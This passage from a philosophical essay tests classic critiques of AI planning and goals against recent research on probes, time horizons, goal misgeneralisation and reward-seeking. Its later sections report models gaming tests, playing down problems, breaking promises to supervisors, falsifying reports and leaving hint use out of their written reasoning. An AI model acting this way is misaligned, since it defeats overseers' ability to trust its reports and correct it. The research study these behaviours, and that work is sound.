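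One of the squares that mattered most was where the player's *second* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that correctly identified this move from the network's activity 92 per cent of the time. Diogo Cruz reported in 2025 that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

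As Bush and colleagues point out, Jenner's team found look-ahead but didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network could represent one good continuation without having compared it with others. But the result still weakens Dreyfus's argument from fast chess. Leela's network picks a move in one pass, with nothing that resembles deliberation, yet its representations of future moves affect the choice. The brain of a grandmaster who simply sees the best move might look ahead too, and we couldn't tell from the speed of the move or the grandmaster's experience of making it.

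### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sokoban is a harder test of Dreyfus's account of skill than tennis is. Dreyfus compared skilled movement to a river, which flows downhill without representing the lowest point. But a river can't climb out of one valley to reach a deeper one, and a Sokoban player often has to push a box away from its target to get it there.

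Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. It learned from 250 million steps of play. Researchers already knew that agents of this type play as if they planned. These agents outperform MuZero, which has an explicit world model and search, and they solve more puzzles if made to wait before moving.

The researchers trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from the agent's internal activity: the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both facts are about the future, so the training labels came from what the agent later did. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers. The probes did far better when given the agent's activity than when given the picture of the board, so they weren't simply computing the answers themselves.

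Together, the readings for all the squares give a picture of what the agent is going to do. They usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, a short route appears first, and then a longer one replaces it because the short one wouldn't work. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start, the readings became steadily better at predicting its later moves.

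To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers designed puzzles with a short way and a long way to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short way. They then changed the agent's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as part of its path. The agent solved the puzzle by the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of its three layers they changed, compared with about 30 per cent after random changes of a similar size. Redirecting a box instead of the agent worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

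This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which a bad route disappears. But the probe readings improve the longer the agent waits, and they emerged in training at about the point when waiting began to help, which is hard to explain if the agent has only a large stock of habits. The plans also reach much further ahead than in chess, since the probes cover the rest of the puzzle, often dozens of moves.

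Nobody told the agent to plan, and its reward depended only on what happened in the game. This makes it a much better example than Shakey of what training does. Its planning also resembles the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues worried about, although Bush's team didn't look for a stored objective. The agent's design may have helped, since its hidden units form a grid that matches the board and it processes each position several times before moving. The team also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

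### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models produce one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku still plans beyond the next word. Asked for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote that his hunger was "like a starving rabbit".

Patterns of activity standing for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the second. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme, rather than writing whatever followed naturally and finding a rhyme when it got to the last word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green".

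The whole line changed to suit its new ending, so the choice of rhyme affected the words before it. The model had two candidate endings and built a sentence towards one, looking ahead about half a dozen words. That plan is very short, and the experiment doesn't show that the model compared the lines each rhyme would produce. But preparing for the rhyme helps a network predict the words before it more accurately, and next-word prediction was all that the first stage of the model's training rewarded.

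### Plans in writing

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. When models are rewarded for correct answers that a program can check, they more often write text that divides a problem into steps, compares two approaches or goes back over a mistake. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, learned to correct itself mainly through reinforcement learning.

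Agents do the same on longer jobs. A programming agent may write a list of steps, carry out the first, read the error message and revise the list. The list is an explicit representation, like Shakey's plans. Shakey's plans were in a formal notation with one meaning, and a program could execute them, but an agent's plan is in English, with steps like "fix the failing tests". The model has to work out what such a step requires each time, which is how Agre and Chapman thought people use plans.

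METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task such agents can complete. It times skilled people on the tasks, has an agent attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the agent's chance of success is roughly

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off with length. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. With $\beta = 1$, for instance, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of 10 hours, and 95 per cent of the time only at tasks of about two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do.

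The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

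The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

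METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the complex programming tasks on software that runs trained models. The investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that the length of real task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than estimates based on METR's chart imply. Faisal gives Naam's figures as 16 and nine minutes. The multiples are rough because the comparison relies on extrapolating from other benchmark scores, but the gap between test tasks and office work is clearly large.

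### Long tasks and long plans

A time horizon of a week doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can plan a week ahead. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that nobody could have listed at the start. An agent can get a long way by reading the latest error and responding to it, much as Pengi responded to the latest arrangement of ice cubes. This resembles the situated action that Suchman described. But the agent still has to remember what it has tried, and METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task.

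Horizons therefore show that agents can sustain a complicated task, but they don't measure how much of it the agents planned beforehand. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the written plan, as Bush's team did with the Sokoban agent's plan.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did a simple version of this in 2023, comparing a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning. The reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of answers on algebra problems but fewer than 10 per cent on three sets of science questions, so on the science questions it was mostly recitation. The model is now very old, but newer models can probably also use written reasoning on some tasks and merely recite it on others.

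A written plan can also leave out part of what determines the action. In 2025 another Anthropic team put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Newer models also rely less on written reasoning. When testers stopped GPT-6 Astra from writing any, it still solved 70 per cent of a set of Tower of London puzzles, which psychologists use to test planning in people, compared with 37 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Under the same restriction, Astra solved 78 per cent of chess puzzles, up from 34 per cent, but only 15 per cent of KenKen number puzzles. A model that writes nothing down may therefore still have worked something out, though these scores don't show whether it looks ahead internally or recognises patterns, a question the chess networks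 also raise.

Written plans probably matter more on the longest tasks. An unwritten plan can last for a while because the network draws on activity from earlier tokens, as it did with the rhyme. But a long job can produce more text than the model can take in at once. The software then often replaces the older text with a summary, and an unwritten plan is lost unless the model works it out again. So the agent has good reason to keep notes, and those notes affect what it does next. Nobody seems to have measured well how strictly an agent follows its notes over a week's work.

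Chapman's claim that activity doesn't require plans still holds. Pengi worked without them, and a neural network can play chess at grandmaster level with no search and perhaps very little look-ahead. Agre's view that a plan is something an agent consults has held up even better, since it describes a programming agent's to-do list more accurately than it describes anything built in 1987. But the critics' work would not have led a reader to expect planning to emerge in a box-pushing agent whose developers hadn't built it in. Training seems to produce planning when acting without it leads to failure, as in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be pushed out again.

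This would also help explain why agents remain weak where nobody can score the result quickly. In METR's update, according to Faisal, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of them good enough. The best model, Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Planning such a project requires predicting which idea will be worth the effort, and training corrects those predictions far less often than it corrects programs that fail their tests.

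## Goals and utility functions

A planner needs some standard for choosing between courses of action. Shakey's planner stored its goal as a formula and searched for actions that would make the formula true. The other half of claim 3 is that intelligent action needs no such stored goal. Herbert, a can-collecting robot from Brooks's laboratory, had no stored goal, but Toto, a map-making robot from the same laboratory, did.

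Finding that a trained system has a stored goal is different from finding that it has a stable tendency. A stored goal is an inner state that stands for an outcome and steers the system towards it, so changing that state should steer the system towards a different outcome. A stable tendency is a pattern of behaviour in which the system keeps producing an outcome, even in situations its training didn't cover, regardless of the inner states behind it. Herbert had a tendency to return cans but no stored goal. Some studies cited in this debate don't establish either one.

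### Purpose without a target

Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty the idea of "maximal grip", the body's tendency to move towards the best hold on its situation. Someone looking at a painting steps to the distance from which both the whole and the details are clear, without first working out what that distance is. An expert tennis player senses only whether her swing is getting closer to what the situation requires. She doesn't aim for a particular racket angle, and she couldn't describe the ideal swing if asked. Dreyfus concluded that skilled action "can be purposive without the agent entertaining a purpose".

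Dreyfus agreed with the philosopher John Searle that an action must have conditions of success, but he rejected Searle's claim that the person acting must have them in mind, or at least be able to become aware of them. His analogy, taken from Merleau-Ponty, is a soap bubble. The film starts out misshapen and becomes a sphere as each bit of soap responds to the forces acting on it, although no part of the film contains a plan of a sphere.

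Dreyfus saw a difficulty in this. In the game of "hot and cold", the searcher doesn't need to know where the hidden object is, but the person calling out "warmer" does. If the tennis player can sense that she is getting warmer, something in her would seem to know where the target is. Dreyfus answered with a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which experience shapes the connections in the brain so that its activity behaves like a ball on a hilly landscape. If $E(x)$ is the height of the landscape at state $x$, a simple version of the idea is

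$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla E(x),$$

which means that the activity always moves in the direction of steepest descent. The slope under the ball is enough to determine which way is "warmer", so nothing has to mark the bottom of the valley. Dreyfus allowed that one could call the valley a representation, but only in the very weak sense that it incorporates past experience and leads to action.

An observer could invert this landscape by defining $U = -E$ and describe the same brain as climbing towards higher $U$. $U$ looks very much like a utility function, though the brain contains no list of outcomes with numbers attached. Maximal grip and the utility picture can therefore both correctly describe the same system. They conflict only if someone claims that the utility function is a separate part that the system consults.

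Dreyfus's evidence about the tennis player is mostly how playing feels to her, which is a poor guide to whether her brain stores a target. He also restricted his claim to absorbed, practised action. He agreed with Searle that people act with a goal in mind when they are learning a skill or when something interrupts them.

He pointed out that in reinforcement learning the researcher defines what counts as success, whereas for an agent in the world it depends on some kind of satisfaction. Whether anything could be a success *for* a machine is a separate question, but the remark is a useful reminder that the standard in training comes from the researcher. Training does resemble a ball rolling downhill, since nothing in the network has to describe the bottom of the slope. But the researcher supplies the slope, and once training ends, the policy may or may not contain something that takes its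 place.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe the reward hypothesis as the view that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. They count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field. The hypothesis is about how to describe a goal, so even if it is true, it leaves open whether the agent has stored one.

### The money pump

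Some risk theorists expect advanced systems to acquire something like a utility function because agents without one would harm themselves. The usual illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap something for a thing it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C, which the agent prefers to A, so it pays a dollar. The trader then offers B in exchange for C, and the agent pays again. Finally the trader offers A in exchange for B, and the agent pays a third time. It now has A, as it did at the start, and is three dollars poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need

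$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).$$

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences fit a utility function. The agent must have a preference between any two options or be indifferent between them, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. If it prefers A to B, it must still prefer A when both come with the same chance of getting some third option instead. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ is its utility. Omohundro used this kind of reasoning to predict that goal-seeking systems would end up with utility functions.

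But the argument shows only that a certain inconsistency can lose an agent money, not that anyone will build or train agents without it. The pump works only if a trader offers the right swaps in the right order and the agent accepts each one without considering the previous one. Training removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers reward during training. Developers who want an agent to handle money will certainly try to stop it from buying back its own goods, so agents will probably become consistent about the things people check, but that falls far short of valuing everything on one scale.

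The requirement that an agent can compare any two options is especially doubtful. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris with a bonus to the same job without one, but has no preference between either of these and a job in Rome. It might trade Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and end up worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid this loss with a simple policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy still has no utility function that ranks all three jobs.

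Another objection, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah set out in 2018, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can range over whole histories of the world. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it would in fact do at each point, and 0 to every other history. The agent that paid three dollars for nothing maximises a function of this kind, and so do Watt's governor and a stone. Having a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour if the function can be about anything. It does rule out some behaviour if the function can only be about outcomes such as money and goods, but the money pump doesn't establish that an agent cares only about those outcomes.

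A consistent agent also doesn't have to want as much as possible of anything. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay on a paper by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to be a good father, which takes some money but not an unlimited amount. The essay suggests that AI systems trained on human writing may acquire values of this sort, which are about how to live rather than how much of something to get. This is speculative, but the money pump argument doesn't count against it.

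### Treating a system as if it had goals

Dennett argued that talk of a system's goals can be true even if the system stores no utility function. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing works as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. For Dennett, a system we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals.

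One of his examples is a chess programmer's remark that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program. The program contained many explicit representations, but none amounted to a rule about bringing out the queen. The tendency came from the way its parts worked together.

This deals with Shah's objection better than the utility theorem does. We can write down the utility function that fits the stone's history only if we already know what the stone will do, so the function predicts nothing. The claim "it wants to checkmate you" predicts many moves in advance and could turn out to be wrong. Attributing a goal to Watt's governor adds little to its equations, but for a network with billions of weights, attributing a goal may be the only practical way to predict what it will do.

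The stance has a serious weakness, though. Two systems can fit the same goal in every situation we have seen and then behave differently in the next one, and we find out which description was right only after that happens.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

This happens regularly in reinforcement learning. In the best-known case, reported in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over pits and monsters to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and anyone watching would have said that the agent wanted it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

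In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent collected keys it had no use for. Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar failure the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points.

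These agents had stable tendencies, since they kept behaving in recognisable and competent ways in situations they hadn't met before. None of the results establishes that the agents stored a goal, because "go right and jump over obstacles" describes a habit just as well as an aim, and nobody examined the agents' internal workings. The tendencies were also easy to change. When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels, the failure became much less common.

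In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined the network inside an agent of this kind, which controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised the activity at another point in a channel, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze instead, though they could only partly control where it went.

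That is good evidence of a stored goal. The activity represents a place, the network uses it to steer, and changing it redirects the mouse, much as exciting a different landmark redirected Toto. The taxi network's goal compass passes a similar test, although its destination was part of the input. But the mouse doesn't fit the utility picture well. The network stored the cheese's position in several parts of itself, and the mouse was also drawn to the corner, more strongly in some mazes than in others. Brooks's claim that a machine can do without an explicit goal still holds, because Herbert worked without one. But as with maps and plans, he would not have expected training to produce an explicit goal by itself.

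Goals can also generalise correctly. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* repeats an example from Ngo's paper. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it then also followed instructions in French. Before the test, an observer could not have been sure whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general or only those in English. Dreyfus and Dreyfus found the same ambiguity in learned categories, and here it applies to goals.

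Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities on a larger scale. They studied more than 100 ways of training an agent on one or more tasks in succession and tested the trained agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They suggest that salient features of the environment helped drive the agents' behaviour. If that holds up, it would help predict when agents will go wrong, but it is again a finding about tendencies.

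### Consistent preferences in language models

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in a paper called *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models' preferences fit a utility function over outcomes. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a sum of money to changes in the world at large, and asked models many times which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

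$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variations are 0.5, the fraction is about 0.85 and the language model should choose $x$ about 80 per cent of the time.

The utility function fitted larger models' preferences better than smaller models'. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparing three outcomes in pairs gives eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would be circular a quarter of the time. The largest models were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. Unlike a utility function over whole histories, this one could easily have failed to fit, so its fit is evidence about the models' preferences.

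Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing, such as one implying that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in the same year that results like this depend heavily on how researchers put the question. When they added an option to treat the lives as equal, much of the apparent favouritism disappeared. Someone forced to choose which of two strangers to save might always pick the one on the left without valuing that person more.

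*Stated values, revealed habits*, from the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, questions more broadly whether simple dilemmas can measure models' values. It argues that models' behaviour depends strongly on context, that the dilemmas are too unrealistic to predict what models do in use, and that "values" may be a misleading metaphor from human psychology. Models may also give the answer an evaluator is likely to approve of.

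Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity with linear probes, more accurately in larger models. Without an intervention on that activity, this result shows only an implicit representation. Their study therefore shows a stable tendency in models' answers, which is more than many people expected of a network trained on the writing of millions of people who disagree. It doesn't show that a model stores a goal, or that the same ranking governs what a model does as an agent.

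### The "hot mess" study

A study from early 2026 points in a different direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They ran each model repeatedly on the same problem and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

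Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, two archers could both have a mean squared error of 10. If one archer's arrows land on average 1 centimetre to the left of the target with a variance of 9, the incoherence is 0.9. If the other's land on average 3 centimetres to the left with a variance of 1, the incoherence is 0.1, and only this archer seems to be aiming at something other than the target.

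Errors became less coherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The researchers inferred that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

This inference is too quick. Incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If the squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and the variance from 3 to 1, incoherence doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, although the model is now more accurate and more consistent. Scattered errors are also compatible with a fixed goal. A chess player who wants to win every game will still lose in different ways, because the hard positions and the mistakes vary from game to game. The study does not show that the models have a stored goal or a stable tendency.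 It is reasonable evidence that most errors by the models it tested, which were well behind the best models of late 2026, did not come from a single wrong aim, but it is little evidence about what guides a model when it succeeds.

Scattered errors can also develop into a tendency. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that write the expected answers into their code to pass tests, or play down problems in their work. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles an effort to do well in training and evaluation.

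### Seeking reward

If a grader gives high marks for exactly what the developer wants, a model that aims for high marks behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

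They could not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models may recognise this as a test. In one case a model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that took certain facts for granted. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader favoured one way of writing a loop in Python and users favoured another. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. If $f$ is a feature of the code, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

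$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the feature appears in the model's code. Using two opposed preferences matters. In early trials, a model that learned only what one party liked often inferred that the others liked it too, so a change in its code didn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

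The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the effect also appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

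This tendency is stable and more general than running to the right in CoinRun. The invented preferences were new to the model, and its behaviour followed them whatever they were, which requires some representation of what the grader rewards. Dreyfus had noted that the researcher defines success in reinforcement learning. These versions of o3 seem to have learned to treat that definition as a fact about the world and to act on it.

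The experiment is still not clear evidence of a stored goal, because it changed what the model believed about the grader, not whatever makes the grader's approval matter to the model. That could be a single inner state or a large collection of habits such as "find out what the tests check, then do that". Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found evidence from inside a model, Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the model used that representation, but a representation of the grader is closer to a belief about the world than to a goal.

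The method also can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. All of them would lead a model to follow the grader in the tests on o3.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a less capable model, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result. But the o3 result comes from a single training run that outsiders can't examine, and it would be unwise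 to assume that it holds for every model trained this way.

### Which tendencies training spreads

A tendency can spread through training even if nobody rewards it, because it happens to accompany something that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

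Here $z$ measures the trait, and a bar marks an average. The variable $w$ is reproductive success or, in training, how strongly reward favours an attempt. The first term gives the effect of selection, and the second covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem mention the grader, and these succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that mentions the grader rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The increase of 0.1 is the covariance between mentioning the grader and succeeding (0.05) divided by the average success rate (0.5).

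*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested this on patterns of activity inside a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers trained only the layers after the first 12, so a given text always produced the same activity in layer 12, and the average activity there could change only if the model wrote different texts. This removes the second term of the equation. Over 20 rounds of training, patterns that had accompanied correct answers at the start tended to become stronger, and those that had accompanied wrong answers tended to become weaker, though by varying amounts. This is evidence about how tendencies arise, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal or a tendency to pursue one.

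*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when this process would favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. The paper hypothesises that more varied training favours reasoning about reward. If 1,000 training attempts are split evenly across 10 games, a trick that works in only one game can earn reward in at most 100 attempts. With 100 games, that limit falls to 10, whereas reasoning about what gets rewarded could earn reward in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

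*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) turns such arguments into a framework that researchers can test on real training runs. The framework tracks how common a trait is without assuming what produces it, so it applies whether the trait comes from a stored goal or a bundle of habits, and isn't evidence for either explanation.

If variety in training does favour reward-seeking, using it to correct one kind of wrongly generalised goal could encourage another. Moving the coin around in a few levels taught the CoinRun agent to stop running past it, because going right no longer earned the same reward as getting the coin. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well however many environments its developers add, so variety alone will not correct its goal.

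## Whether a system with nothing at stake can have goals

A late version of o3 broke its promise to a supervisor because it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks. Nobody at OpenAI had asked it to do this. Under Claim 5, the model still had no purpose of its own, because only living, self-maintaining beings can have purposes. No test result could refute this claim, so we can only judge it by the argument for it.

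### From staying alive to having a point of view

The argument begins with a single cell. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes how the cell's membrane keeps chemicals close enough together to react, and how the reactions make the parts that repair the membrane. Each process makes the other possible, which the paper calls operational closure. The cell still needs things from outside, much as a plant needs sunlight.

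The processes are also precarious, meaning that each would stop without the others. The membrane would break down and the reactions would run out, so a cell survives only by constantly rebuilding itself. This account builds on work by Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana, who described living things as self-producing.

Closure and precariousness don't seem to be enough for a purpose. In a candle flame, heat turns wax into vapour and the burning vapour supplies the heat. Each process stops without the other, but hardly anyone would say that the flame is trying to stay alight. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) therefore added another requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether its state is improving or getting worse, and regulates itself accordingly. Thompson (2011) agrees that self-production without adaptivity isn't enough for a purpose.

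Enactivists argue that once a system meets all these conditions, some things are good or bad for it by a standard that comes from the system itself. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium but not for a stone. They conclude that the bacterium has a point of view from which its surroundings matter, and they call its behaviour sense-making. They don't have to hold that it feels anything. *Could all life be sentient* (2025) distinguishes responding to a stimulus from feeling, and treats whether all living things feel as a separate question. Not everyone who uses the label "enactivist" accepts this account. *Living systems* notes that some, such as the philosopher Alva Noë, emphasise the interaction between organism and environment and don't give self-production a central place.

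The argument is strongest in its treatment of boundaries. Whether the boiler is part of a heating control system depends on what we want to explain, but a cell makes and maintains its own boundary whether or not anyone observes it. So the difference between a cell that continues and one that falls apart doesn't depend on an observer's interests.

The weakest step in the argument is from "this keeps the cell going" to "this is good for the cell". A sceptic could accept all the chemistry and still say that the cell merely continues or stops, as a flame does, but has machinery that makes stopping less likely. We could not tell which description is right by observing cells.

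Most of the purposes we care about are also distinct from survival. A honeybee dies after stinging a mammal, and a novelist may ruin her health to finish a book. Di Paolo and Thompson acknowledge that people solve abstract problems, but say that this presupposes the more basic kind of sense-making. That may correctly describe how purposes first arose, but it doesn't follow that every purpose still depends on self-maintenance, or that nothing could acquire a purpose in another way.

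### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland reached a similar conclusion by thinking about language. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on his essay *Understanding natural language* (1979), he thought the deepest obstacle to machine understanding was that computers don't give a damn.

In one of Haugeland's examples, a dog frightened a woman's pet rat, which ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans in public and pulled it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" or "simple" and others to "bashful". He argued that a translator can choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing, and that appreciating this requires a sense of oneself that events can compromise.

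Haugeland's view has failed as a prediction about translation. Language models can choose the word for "bashful" because they have learned from a lot of writing by people who get embarrassed. Dreyfus's argument about bodies needed the same correction, since somebody has to have the experience, but not necessarily the learner. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) applies to language models a version of Haugeland's view that doesn't depend on such tests. In this version, understanding requires caring and being able to take responsibility, so a perfect translation would not show that the translator understood the story.

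Dreyfus, citing Heidegger, argued that engineers can't supply the missing concern by assigning values to things, because values added to facts are only more facts. Suppose a program's database records that a hammer weighs 600 grams, and a programmer adds that its usefulness is 8 out of 10. The program has another number to process, but still nothing matters to it.

This is a good objection to the idea that a label creates concern, but it is a poor guide to what a machine will do, because a number can also control behaviour. Reward, for example, is a number that determines which actions become more probable during training. Similarly, if a robot's program always picks the tool with the highest usefulness score, lowering the hammer's score from 8 to 2 may make the robot leave the hammer behind.

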